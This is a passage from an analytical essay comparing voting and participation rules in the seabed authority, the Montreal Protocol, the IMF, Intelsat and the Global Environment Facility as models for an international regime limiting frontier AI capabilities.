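The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, has tried to use both systems. Two of its subsidiaries, sponsored by the Pacific island states of Nauru and Tonga, hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In March 2025 its American subsidiary announced that it would apply to mine under US law instead. On April 24 President Trump signed Executive Order 14285, directing federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters. The company applied five days later.

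NOAA published the subsidiary's combined application for an exploration licence and a mining permit in August 2026, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Publishes TMC USA's Consolidated Application for an Exploration License* (2026). In September two conservation groups sued NOAA for certifying one of the subsidiary's exploration applications without making the environmental studies public. This was the first such certification under the Trump administration, according to *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, one of the two groups. Certification is a step towards a licence and does not allow any work.

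In November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its licence and mining permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). No report of a decision had appeared by December 5. A second firm, Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026), announced on December 4 that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant. The administration also awarded its first exploration leases for seabed minerals in November, but these cover federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction (Tomassoni, *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, 2026).

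The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* compares the American system with the Authority's in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the part of the Pacific that most interests mining companies. Companies have requested or received from the United States about half as much area there as the Authority has designated for mining activities. Most of the American applications came within 18 months, while the Authority has been issuing exploration contracts for 25 years. Some American claims overlap sites under contract to the Authority, and others overlap sites it has reserved to benefit developing countries. Commercial mining has not begun under either system.

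### How the Authority has responded

The United Nations text of Part XI forbids anyone to acquire rights to these minerals outside its rules and bars recognition of such claims. The United States has not accepted Part XI and does not consider itself bound by it. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's Secretary-General, disagreed in March 2025, warning that "any unilateral action" on deep-sea mining would violate international law.

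The Authority cannot block an American permit, but it can act against companies that also want its contracts. In July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into contractors at risk of breaking their obligations, and in January 2026 the Secretary-General sent questions to all contractors (International Seabed Authority, 2026). The Metals Company's two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the Seabed Disputes Chamber, an international court for such cases, over how it was conducting the inquiry. Nobody had brought a contentious case there before, according to *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). The Chamber issued temporary orders on July 18, 2026, without deciding who was right.

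Two days later, while the inquiry was still under way, the Council extended the contract of the Nauru-sponsored subsidiary. PINA, a Pacific news service, reports that the extension is for five years. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Authority had found the company met all the criteria and that some Council members criticised the decision.

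The Council had little discretion to refuse the extensions. Under the 1994 Agreement, it must extend a contract if the company has tried in good faith to carry out its plan but could not prepare for mining for reasons beyond its control. According to the International Seabed Authority's *Decision of the Council relating to the reports of the Chair* (2026), every company that applied for an extension cited the lack of mining rules. The Authority's delay therefore helped a company whose sister firm was trying to bypass the Authority. In the same decision, the Council kept the inquiry open and stated that the extensions did not limit any later action. The contractors have until the second part of the 2027 session to answer the Council's questions, so a final finding may come long after NOAA's decision.

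At the July meetings, members unanimously supported the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining in the international seabed. They also discussed asking the court for an opinion on mining outside the Convention. They have not agreed on any penalty for the United States or its companies.

### Whether the bargain failed

The 1994 Agreement failed to bring in the United States, but it broke up a rival group of eight industrial states that in 1984 were coordinating their seabed claims outside the Convention. Today the United States is the only country known to accept applications to mine the seabed in international waters on its own authority.

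This isolation gives the members some leverage, since a company with an American permit still needs ships, refineries and customers. The Metals Company depends on Allseas, a Swiss-Dutch offshore contractor, for equipment, according to Greenpeace, which campaigns against seabed mining. Switzerland and the Netherlands are both members and could press Allseas to stop. But there is no evidence yet on whether members would give up jobs or minerals to enforce the rules. Thirty years without American mining are weak evidence of restraint, because collecting the nodules was not yet profitable.

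Developing countries gave up most of the economic promises in Part XI in exchange for the Agreement. Members no longer have to finance the Enterprise, which must begin through joint ventures and still does not operate independently. Companies no longer have to sell it their technology. The production ceiling is gone, and countries whose income from mining on land falls can get help only from the Authority's surplus revenue and voluntary donations. Since nobody has mined the seabed commercially under this regime, these concessions have so far cost developing countries little money.

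They also made the concessions permanent before the Senate had acted. The Agreement could have let the new voting rules lapse if the largest economy had not joined by 1998, when provisional membership ended. That would have put more pressure on Washington, but Britain, Germany and Japan wanted many of the same protections and might have stayed out too.

The loss of control could have serious consequences if mining starts. Forty-six countries now want a pause on deep-sea mining. The mining rules need consensus, so any of these countries with a seat on the Council can hold them up. But once a state requests the rules, the Council has two years to finish them. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider any pending mining plan and can approve it provisionally. Nauru made such a request in 2021, and the deadline passed in 2023. No company has yet applied to the Authority to mine. If one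 did and the Legal and Technical Commission recommended its plan, the Council might be unable to refuse it even if most members wanted a pause.

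## The ozone treaty and limits that a double majority can tighten

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. Its members can vote to tighten a limit, and the new limit binds every member, including those that voted no. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, a state can escape an amendment by not ratifying it. Every country has joined the Protocol despite being bound by such votes, including the United States and China.

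The Protocol mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays. It took effect on January 1, 1989. It first required members to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then to cut it to 80% of that level from 1993 and to 50% from 1998.

### Adjustments and amendments

An adjustment changes the size or date of a cut in a chemical that the treaty already covers. The original text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), requires that members receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that considers it. Members must seek consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The decision normally takes effect six months after the official notice, and no parliament has to ratify it.

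An amendment changes the treaty itself, for instance by adding a chemical. It binds only the states that ratify it, and only once enough of them have done so.

At their meeting in London in June 1990, members used an adjustment to move the 50% cut in CFCs forward from 1998 to 1995 and to end consumption by 2000. They used an amendment to add ten more CFCs and two solvents to the treaty, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

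A government that had ratified a promise to halve its use of CFCs therefore had to eliminate them, without its legislature voting again on the treaty. It could not exempt itself, because the Protocol allows no reservations. A government can withdraw only after four years, and its withdrawal then takes a year to take effect, which is longer than an adjustment takes. But new limits usually apply several years after the decision, so a government could still leave before they apply.

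This power covers only chemicals on the treaty's list, so a state joining in 1988 could foresee the worst result of an adjustment, the closure of an industry it knew well. A threshold regime could divide its powers in the same way. Members might vote to lower the limit on a model's skill at cyberattacks, while a limit on a new capability, such as designing viruses, would need ratification.

The drafters also made the stricter outcome the default. The 50% cut would happen unless two-thirds of the members voting, together accounting for two-thirds of members' consumption, decided to drop it. A 1987 negotiating draft kept by the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's administrative office, had set the consumption share at half, which would have made the cut easier to cancel.

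### One vote under two rules

Under the 1987 rule, an adjustment needed the support of two-thirds of the members voting, and those supporters had to account for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals. The consumption requirement protected large users, much as voting by financial contribution protects large donors in some other bodies.

The London amendment removed the consumption test. According to its text, published by the Ozone Secretariat, a two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other members voting. An evenly split group can therefore block a decision, a slight difference from chambered voting on the seabed Council, where a majority of a group must vote against a decision to block it.

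The London meeting can serve as an example of the change's effect. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) lists 53 member states as present, plus the European Economic Community, which had no extra vote. Roughly 23 of the states were developing countries and 30 were not. If all 53 voted, a two-thirds majority would require 36 votes. The consumption shares below are invented.

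| Who votes no | In favour | 1987 rule | 1990 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 developing countries with 5% of consumption | 41 | Passes | Fails, with only 11 of 23 developing countries in favour |
| 4 industrial countries with 55% of consumption | 49 | Fails, because supporters have only 45% of consumption | Passes, with 23 of 23 and 26 of 30 in favour |

The developing countries gained blocking power in London, and the largest consumers lost it. Under the new rule, 12 developing countries can block a proposal, whereas 18 would have been needed to deny it two-thirds under the old one.

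The large consumers had a reason to accept this. The treaty's 60 members already accounted for over 90% of the production and consumption of these chemicals, but China and India had not joined, and they could undo other countries' cuts by building millions of refrigerators with CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The new voting rule probably mattered less to them than the money that members offered at the same meeting.

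The change now also protects the industrial countries. Developing countries make up about three-quarters of the 198 members, so without the separate majority they could reach two-thirds on their own and tighten a limit against the wishes of every industrial country.

As far as anyone has documented, members have adopted every adjustment by consensus. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 6 November 2025* (2025) quotes Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, telling members that the Protocol "has always found its way to consensus when it mattered most". The possibility of a vote may have made consensus easier, because a government that held out risked members adopting a worse text without its consent. But the treaty's history does not show whether a major producer would obey a limit it had voted against, only that producers will join a regime that can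 impose one.

### What kept the producers in

The treaty could not take effect until at least 11 states or regional organisations had ratified it, together representing two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. No particular country had to ratify, so none could hold up the treaty alone. But most of the large consumers had to join, so a state cutting its own production knew its main competitors would be cutting theirs. The United States ratified in April 1988. Britain and several other European countries followed on December 16, about two weeks before the treaty took effect.

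Trade restrictions made it costly to stay out of the treaty. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members within a year, and later imports of listed products containing them. From 1993 developing members could not export CFCs to non-members, and other members had to count such exports as part of their own consumption. A country outside the treaty would therefore lose suppliers and customers as more countries joined. It could avoid the import bans without ratifying if it met the treaty's limits and supplied data to prove it.

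This threat was also believable because members had little to lose by carrying it out. They were phasing out the chemical anyway, and banning imports of it protected their own companies from outside competitors.

Some producers stood to profit from the cuts. Several companies, including large American ones, already had expertise and patents in replacement chemicals (Rabe, 2026, *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*). A worldwide limit on the old products would create a market for the new ones.

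Poor countries feared this. At the London meeting, one delegate complained that rich countries passed laws to stop the transfer of harmful technology but said they could not guarantee the transfer of safe technology. Another said his country had to turn away investors because of its CFC quota. The original treaty let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years. In London, members added the Multilateral Fund, which covers developing countries' extra costs of complying.

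The Fund has an executive committee of 14, with seven seats for developing countries and seven for other countries. If consensus fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority in each group, so neither donors nor recipients can set the terms or spend the money alone. Britain offered at least $9 million for the first three years, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined the treaty, so the payment was partly a reward for joining. One large potential donor agreed to the scheme on the understanding that it would not set a precedent for other negotiations.

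Scientific panels helped members decide when to tighten the limits. From 1990 the treaty required experts to review the evidence at least every four years, and members had to base any adjustment on the experts' assessments. By the time of the London meeting, scientists had established that CFCs were causing the ozone losses over Antarctica. A government that opposed deeper cuts had to dispute measurements, many of them from American agencies. By contrast, no binding limit depends on the findings of the UN's new AI panel.

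### The Kigali Amendment and the United States

Industry replaced many of the banned chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate strongly. HFCs were not on the treaty's list, so reducing them took an amendment, which members agreed to in Kigali, Rwanda, in 2016. Developed countries must cut HFCs by 85% by the mid-2030s, and developing countries have until the 2040s. By mid-November 2026, 176 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have met their first targets and that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

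The United States ratified the Kigali Amendment six years after it was adopted. Roll Call (2019) described companies and environmental groups pressing the first Trump administration to act. Industry estimated that by staying out, the country could lose more than 30,000 new manufacturing jobs and face trade sanctions. The sanctions were a distant threat, since the ban on trading HFCs with countries outside the amendment begins only in 2033. In December 2020 President Trump signed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which cuts HFCs by 85% by 2036. The Senate approved the amendment in September 2022 by 69 votes to 27, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*. The Senate never approved the seabed treaty, although it too had support from American business.

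President Trump's second administration has kept the United States in the treaty but weakened its participation. In mid-2025 it proposed cancelling American funding. Schonhardt (2025), in *5 things to know about Trump's attacks on the Montreal Protocol*, reported that withdrawal was unlikely, partly because it could hurt American businesses. The United States had supplied about a quarter of the Multilateral Fund since 1991, and Congress later halted the payments, according to Rabe.

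The effect on the Fund became clearer in November 2026, when members met in Kigali to finance it for 2027–2029. An expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica. Members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The previous three-year package was almost $1 billion. The loss of American money probably explains some of the shortfall, although other donors could have given more and the Fund still had a lot of unspent money.

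The administration has also loosened the domestic rules. In May 2026 Trump announced an end to what he called "ridiculous" Biden-era limits, saying this would reduce the cost of living, according to AFP's *Trump eases 'ridiculous' curbs on greenhouse gases used in refrigerants* (2026). The new rule gives industries five more years to stop certain uses of HFCs. Manufacturers and environmental groups sued, and California did the same in July, as Chemnick reports in *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (2026). Industry groups then asked the court to expedite the case because the delay harmed companies that had already invested in complying, as Cheuk reports in *Industry groups ask DC Circuit to fast-track lawsuit over HFC rollback* (2026). By contrast, one refrigeration company is suing because it thinks the rollback did not go far enough, as McKenna reports in *The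 Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (2026).

The United States was still a party to the Kigali Amendment in October 2026, according to *10 Years After Kigali* (Kaur, Doniger and colleagues, 2026). Rabe found in April that Congress had made no formal attempt to repeal the AIM Act, and he expects any American retreat to damage the system without destroying it. Companies that fear losing foreign markets can evidently help keep a reluctant government in a treaty, but they have not been able to make the United States pay its share or meet its own deadlines.

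### How far the comparison with AI holds

A few companies in a few countries made most of the world's CFCs, just as a few companies in a few countries now build most frontier AI, and the harm crosses borders in both cases. Some AI developers want common rules, as some chemical companies did. But Rabe asks whether the Montreal Protocol was a "fluke case", because its methods have proved hard to copy even for other causes of climate change.

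Measurement is one difficulty in applying this approach to AI. Dangerous capabilities have no common unit, and test results depend on the tools and time that testers give the model. Under the ozone treaty, a government can count tonnes of a chemical and multiply them by an agreed figure for the damage each tonne does, so members could debate whether to cut by 50% or 100% without disputing what they were cutting.

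Scientists can also check countries' reports against measurements of the air. In 2025 the treaty's experts found that measured emissions of one gas, HFC-23, were 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes higher than reports and estimates indicated, and they still could not explain the difference. Such measurements can show that somebody is breaking the rules or misreporting, but not who. An AI model running inside a company leaves no comparable trace.

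Cheap substitutes may have mattered even more, because they reduced the loss from being outvoted. The imaginary state in the participation condition would accept a 0.13 chance of a defeat that meant a loss of 30. If substitutes reduced this loss to 10, it would accept a chance of (10 − 6) ÷ 10 = 0.4. With AI, a safer model could replace a dangerous one for many customers, and a developer with better safeguards might welcome a rule that held back its competitors. But a less capable model is a poor substitute if the most capable models are themselves the danger.

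A lead in making CFCs also had no military value. If the United States had closed its factories and another country had secretly kept one open, the ozone layer would have been damaged slightly and American companies would have lost some sales. A government that shelves an advanced AI model while its rival finishes one may fear losing a war. Trade sanctions are unlikely to outweigh that fear, and a government with that fear would have much more at stake in a single vote than any country did under the Montreal Protocol.

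A double majority would work differently with so few developers. If the United States and China formed one group and all other states the other, a majority of the first group would require both countries, so each could veto stricter limits. If the first group also included Britain, France and South Korea, any three of the five could outvote the other two. The United States and China could then no longer block stricter limits, even together, and would have more reason to stay out.

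## Votes weighted by stake at the IMF, Intelsat and the Global Environment Facility

Weighted voting gives a state more votes if it contributes more money or uses a service more, whereas the ozone treaty's double majority gives every country in a group the same vote, however much it produces or pays. A developer state that fears being outvoted might prefer weighted voting, and the United States has joined three bodies with such voting. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble, Intelsat ran the first worldwide satellite network, and the Global Environment Facility pays for environmental projects in poorer countries.

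### Quotas and the 85% majority

Each of the IMF's 191 members has a quota, a sum of money that determines how much it pays in, how much it can normally borrow and most of its votes. Members negotiate the quotas, guided by a formula based mainly on the size of each economy. Every member also receives the same small number of basic votes. These slightly favour small countries, so the United States has about 17.4% of the quotas but only 16.5% of the votes.

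The IMF can approve loans and many policies by a simple majority, but bigger decisions need 70% or 85% of the votes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. Changes to quotas and most amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need 85%. The United States has 16.5% of the votes, so it can block these changes even if every other member supports them, because the others have only 83.5%. No other member has more than 15%, so only the United States can do this alone. Germany, France, Britain and Italy could do it together, with about 16%.

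The United States has kept its veto at the IMF even though its share of the votes has fallen far below the roughly one third it held in the 1940s. When that share was about to drop below 20% in the 1970s, members raised the largest majority required for any decision from 80% to 85%. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) describes the fall as a choice by the United States, which made room for new members and reduced its financial commitment but protected its veto.

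A high threshold also makes it harder for the largest member to get its own proposals passed. *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) reviews research on this using the Banzhaf index, which counts how often a member could change the result by switching sides. Suppose four members have 40, 20, 20 and 20 votes. If a decision needs more than half the votes, the largest member can change the result in six of the eight ways the others can vote, and each small member can do so in two, so the largest has half the voting power by this measure. If a decision needs 85%, all four must agree, and each has a quarter of the voting power.

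The IMF's rules therefore protect the United States more from changes to the institution than from individual decisions. The United States can veto a change to the distribution of votes, though it could be outvoted on a loan. A threshold regime could copy this by letting a majority rule on particular models while giving developer states a veto over changes to the treaty's scope. But a developer state might fear a ruling on its best model more than any amendment to the treaty.

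### The 2010 reform and China's bank

IMF members agreed in December 2010 to double the quotas and shift some of the votes to fast-growing economies. China's share would rise from under 4% to about 6%, making it the third-largest member after the United States and Japan. The American share would fall by only a fraction of a percentage point, and the United States would keep its veto.

Congress nevertheless delayed the reform for five years. Some Republicans objected to putting more American money at risk and to the IMF's large loans to indebted European governments. Congress approved the reform in December 2015, and it took effect the next month. The Bretton Woods Committee's *BWC Backgrounder* attributes the delay largely to the struggle between Congress and the executive branch. As with the seabed treaty, other governments had made a deal with an administration that could not carry it out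 on its own, but this time Congress eventually agreed.

Meanwhile, China started the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. President Xi proposed it in October 2013, and it opened in January 2016, days before the IMF reform took effect. Britain, Germany and France joined despite American objections. China has 26.4% of the votes and the most important decisions need 75%, so China can veto them, as the United States can at the IMF.

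The Congressional Research Service reports that China's frustration with its voting share was widely seen as one of its motives for founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. China probably had other motives too, since it had large reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad. The bank also competes more with the World Bank than with the IMF, which China never left. China commits about $63 billion to the IMF beyond its quota of about $40 billion, although the extra money brings no votes.

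This was still a partial exit, by a rising state rather than the leading one. A voting system that satisfies the strongest current members may drive away a state that expects to become stronger. In a threshold regime, that state could be India or another country that began to build frontier AI after others had divided up the votes.

The 2010 reform did not solve the problem for long. In 2024 China had 17.7% of the world economy, but it still has about 6% of the IMF's votes. GlobalCapital's *IMF must rebalance vote shares to avoid division* reports that applying the 2010 formula again would give China over seven more percentage points and take around 2.5 from the United States. The American share would then be about 14%, too small for a veto. But such a change needs 85% of the votes, so the United States can block it and keep its veto, just as the permanent members of the Security Council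 can block the removal of theirs.

In 2023 members agreed to increase total quotas by $320 billion without changing any member's share. Chatham House's *The IMF must keep pace with a changing world economy* (2025) doubts that China would accept this a second time, and a refusal could leave the IMF short of money to lend. The next review is due to end in June 2028. In a statement published by Japan's Ministry of Finance, the IMF's committee of finance ministers endorsed principles, named after Diriyah in Saudi Arabia, to guide that discussion.

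### Stone's argument about informal control

In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone argues that voting shares are only part of how international organisations work, which is why a leading state might accept fewer votes than its power would suggest. In his account, the leading state has a good alternative to membership, and the other members want it to stay. Most decisions matter little to it, but a few matter a great deal. The other members can therefore have a generous share of the formal votes, as long as the leading state can take over informally when something important is at stake.

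The participation condition shows why this could attract both sides. The imaginary state in the example stayed out because it faced a 0.2 chance of losing 30. Suppose it can use informal influence to avoid every serious defeat and is outvoted only on minor matters, losing 3 each time. Membership is then worth 10 − (0.2 × 3) = 9.4, well above its outside option of 6, so it joins. The other states keep real authority over ordinary business, but they have less reason to take part if the leading state intervenes too often, so it has to intervene sparingly.

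Stone's main evidence comes from IMF loans. IMF staff negotiate a loan with the borrowing government, then send it to the Executive Board, where the members' representatives vote. The board almost never rejects a loan. A government that wants to influence one therefore has to get involved early, and the US Treasury, a short walk from the IMF's headquarters, is well placed to do so.

In a 2008 article, Stone analysed the policy conditions attached to IMF loans from 1992 to 2002. He found that countries important to the United States received less demanding conditions, but only when they were vulnerable enough to call on American help. IMF staff had broad freedom to set the terms for ordinary borrowers in ordinary times. This pattern matches the theory better than constant American control, or none, would.

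During the Mexican crisis of 1995, the United States pressed for a record IMF loan to Mexico, and the board approved it even though several European directors abstained. The Congressional Research Service cites several studies suggesting that American allies get more favourable treatment from the IMF and similar lenders.

This evidence doesn't prove that American officials caused the lenient terms. A crisis in a country that matters to the United States may also threaten the world economy, and IMF staff might relax the terms for that reason without pressure from the Treasury. Stone's finding about vulnerable countries makes this explanation less likely, but records of private pressure are almost always incomplete.

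If Stone is right, voting shares could mislead about who controls a threshold regime. Other states might hold most of the votes while the regime depended on American companies for access to models and on American experts to interpret the tests. An American government could then more easily accept rules that let it be outvoted, because it could influence the evidence before the vote. But informal control works best for a single leading state. China, without the same contacts, would have good reason to distrust this arrangement and would want its protection written into the treaty.

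### The United States and the IMF in 2026

The United States remains the IMF's largest member. President Trump's January 2026 withdrawal order did not include the IMF, even though Project 2025, a conservative plan for his administration, had called for leaving both it and the World Bank, as The New Republic's *Will Trump Finally Kill the Bretton Woods System?* points out.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in April that the United States was committed to a "strong, quota-based, and adequately resourced IMF", and that this included getting the 2023 quota increase through Congress. Lawder reported for Reuters that Congress had left the increase out of a spending bill in March. The administration asked for it again in its 2027 budget. The increase would not change any member's voting share, so Congress can be slow to approve a measure even when it doesn't threaten the American veto.

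In October Bessent urged the IMF to look harder at exchange rates and "non-market policies and practices", according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'* (2026). He also called the planned end of World Bank lending to China "an important milestone". The administration has found both institutions useful in its economic dispute with China, which gives it a reason to stay. Good Authority's *What the US would lose if it left the IMF* argues that leaving would also weaken confidence in the dollar and end American influence over loans to friendly governments such as Argentina's.

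Critics see too much American influence. In its *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026), the Bretton Woods Project, a campaign group that monitors the IMF and World Bank, accuses the US administration of trying to turn the two institutions into tools of "America First" policy, most obviously by attacking the World Bank's climate work. If the accusation is fair, the United States is testing how much open pressure the other members will tolerate. Borrowers may tolerate a lot, because most have few other lenders to turn to.

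The administration has been less attentive to filling its formal positions. According to the Congressional Research Service, in June 2026 the Senate had not confirmed any of the American representatives at the IMF or World Bank for their posts, and civil servants were filling in. Their votes carry the same weight as those of confirmed representatives, but they may have less influence in discussions.

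### Intelsat's first voting rules

The United States has fought to keep a veto at the IMF, but at Intelsat it began with a majority of the votes and agreed to give it up within a decade.

In the early 1960s, the United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but well ahead in communications satellites. It could have built a satellite network by itself, but it chose to share one through Intelsat. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a model for a joint AI project, explains why. President Kennedy wanted a quick success that would impress developing countries, and a network imposed by one country would have impressed them less. The United States also needed other governments to reserve radio frequencies and allow ground stations on their territory.

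In 1962 Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to represent the United States. American officials kept the negotiations away from the UN, where they expected demands for one vote per country, and dealt mainly with Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology.

The interim agreement opened for signature on August 20, 1964. Each member's votes equalled its share of the investment. Negotiators had based the shares on forecasts of long-distance telephone traffic. The FCDO's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists shares of 61% for the United States, 8.4% for Britain, and 6.1% each for France and West Germany. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5%, and the rest of Europe had the remaining 9.9%. Calls between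 the mainland and places such as Hawaii helped raise the American share.

At Intelsat, the United States could decide routine matters alone, but not 14 listed subjects, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges and large contracts. A proposal on any of these needed 12.5 more votes than the largest member held. The United States held 61, so the threshold was 73.5. For some decisions needed to get the first worldwide network running, the margin fell to 8.5 if members had not agreed within 60 days.

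| In favour | Votes | First 60 days: 73.5 needed | Afterwards: 69.5 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 61.0 | Fails | Fails |
| United States and Britain | 69.4 | Fails | Fails |
| United States, Canada, Australia and Japan | 69.5 | Fails | Passes |
| United States, Britain and France | 75.5 | Passes | Passes |
| Everyone except the United States | 39.0 | Fails | Fails |

The Europeans could therefore delay the United States for two months on the most urgent decisions, but they could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all agreed with it. The United States could veto any decision, but it always needed some European support to pass one on the other listed subjects.

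The agreement also protected the American majority as Intelsat grew. Newcomers' original shares could total no more than 17%, and existing members' shares would shrink in proportion to make room. Admitting newcomers could therefore reduce the American share from 61% to 50.6% (61 × 0.83), but no lower.

### What the early members gained

The original members also kept most of their shares, while dozens of later ones divided the 17%. Members that joined after the first six months had to accept whatever financial terms Intelsat's governing committee set.

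Joining early also gave countries a say in the network's design and a chance to win work on it. When bids were equal in price, quality and delivery time, Intelsat tried to distribute contracts in proportion to members' shares. Members could use inventions from this work in Intelsat equipment without paying royalties. For European companies that had fallen behind, access to American technology may have mattered more than a few extra votes.

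The members' most valuable gain was a promise to renegotiate. The committee had to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States then had to call a conference. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink, so the other states could hope to bargain from a stronger position. The United States accepted this because it cared most about the early choices, especially the type of satellite, which it wanted to serve developing countries as well as the busy Atlantic routes.

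Despite the promise, the United States could have kept its majority by refusing to accept a permanent agreement, because the interim one would stay in force until it was replaced. A fixed end date for the majority would have prevented this, but might also have deterred the United States from signing.

### The permanent agreement and the 40% cap

Negotiations began in 1969 and ended in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* counts 85 nations that took part in founding the new organisation. Comsat lost its role as manager after a transition, and regional satellite systems became easier to set up.

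A new Board of Governors took most of the important decisions. A governor's votes depended on how much the members he represented used the network, up to a cap of 40%. Any votes above the cap went in equal parts to the other governors. The text of Article IX published by JAXA, Japan's space agency, provides two ways to pass a substantive decision if the board could not agree unanimously:

- At least four governors vote for it, and together they have two-thirds of the votes.
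- All but three of the governors vote for it, however many votes they have.

With 40% of the votes, the United States could block the first route by itself, since the others had only 60%, but it could not block the second. If 21 governors on a board of 24 voted for a proposal, it would pass even if the three opponents were the United States, Britain and West Germany and together held most of the votes. If a fourth governor joined them, the proposal would fail.

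The largest member thus lost its veto over these decisions but needed only three allies to block one, so the smaller members could override it if they were nearly unanimous. In a threshold regime, a developer state might accept such an override more readily than majority rule, since it would lose only when almost no other member agreed with it.

Intelsat's voting shares also followed use, so other countries' shares grew as they sent more traffic by satellite, without a new treaty or a vote in Congress. This spared Intelsat the kind of dispute that China has with the IMF.

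Forethought reports that Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously even under the interim agreement, so nobody knows how the United States would have reacted to repeated defeats. Losing a vote would also have done fairly little harm, because governments were arguing over satellites and contracts, and their armed forces kept separate systems for secret communications.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat as a founding member. It made few international calls, so the formula would have given it little influence, and in 1971 it started a smaller network called Intersputnik. Intelsat could succeed without the Soviet Union because its satellites worked just as well for everyone else, but a threshold regime would find it harder to succeed without China.

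### The Facility's two counts

The Global Environment Facility began in 1991 as a trial programme run largely by the World Bank. Developing countries wanted each state to have an equal vote, as at the UN, while donors wanted votes weighted by contribution. Talks broke down in December 1993, but governments reached a compromise in Geneva the following March.

The Facility's Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Most represent a group of countries. The Council tries to reach consensus. If it fails and a member asks for a formal vote, a decision needs the support of 60% of participating countries and of countries that together have made 60% of contributions.

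The Facility has 186 participants, so a proposal needs the support of at least 112 to pass the first test, the count by country. Suppose 140 participants, which have made only 20% of the contributions, support giving the poorest countries a larger share of the money. The proposal passes the first test with 75% of participants but fails the second, the count by contributions. If the donors then propose stricter conditions on grants and win the support of 46 countries with 80% of the contributions, their proposal passes the second test but fails the first.

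At the Global Environment Facility, either 75 countries or donors with more than 40% of the contributions can block a decision. No single donor has come close to 40%, so the United States lacks the veto it has at the IMF.

The Council is not known to have held such a vote. Its members have settled their disagreements by consensus, so its record, like the ozone treaty's, cannot show whether a large contributor would accept losing a vote.

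Donors also have influence beyond their votes. They discuss policy when they meet every four years to promise new money. In the early 2000s, the United States pressed for a system that based grants partly on countries' performance. The Council adopted one in 2005, although many developing countries disliked the idea. This fits Stone's argument that a donor can accept a limited vote more easily if it can decide later whether to pay.

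The January 2026 withdrawal order did not name the Facility, so it did not end American participation. American funding is less secure, since the administration's 2026 budget proposal asked Congress to stop contributing. The voting rule counts all past contributions, so if a donor stops paying, its share of the votes shrinks gradually as others pay more.

### What an AI regime could count

A threshold regime would need a measure of stake other than money. Computing power is an obvious candidate, and by the UN panel's count the United States has about 75% of the capacity in the largest AI supercomputers and China 15%. Under the Facility's rule, the United States could then block any decision alone, but China could not. China would have little reason to join under that rule, or under a 40% cap like Intelsat's, which would still leave the United States with more than a third of the votes.

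Weighting votes by computing power would also reward countries for building more AI data centres, which would speed up the race that the regime is supposed to control. By contrast, a country that pays more into the IMF or the Facility gives it more to lend or spend. Basing the shares on computing power at a past date would remove the incentive to build, but the next country to develop frontier AI would then be under-represented, as China is at the IMF.

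## Shipping emissions and corporate tax, 2025–2026

The United States has a large enough share of the vote at the International Monetary Fund to block major decisions alone. At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, and in the UN General Assembly, it has one vote like every other member. Majorities in both bodies had begun to move towards rules it disliked, and in 2025 it resisted without leaving either. It threatened governments that planned to vote for the shipping emissions rules. It also walked out of UN talks on corporate tax and won an exemption for its companies from tax rules agreed elsewhere.

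### How the IMO can bind its members

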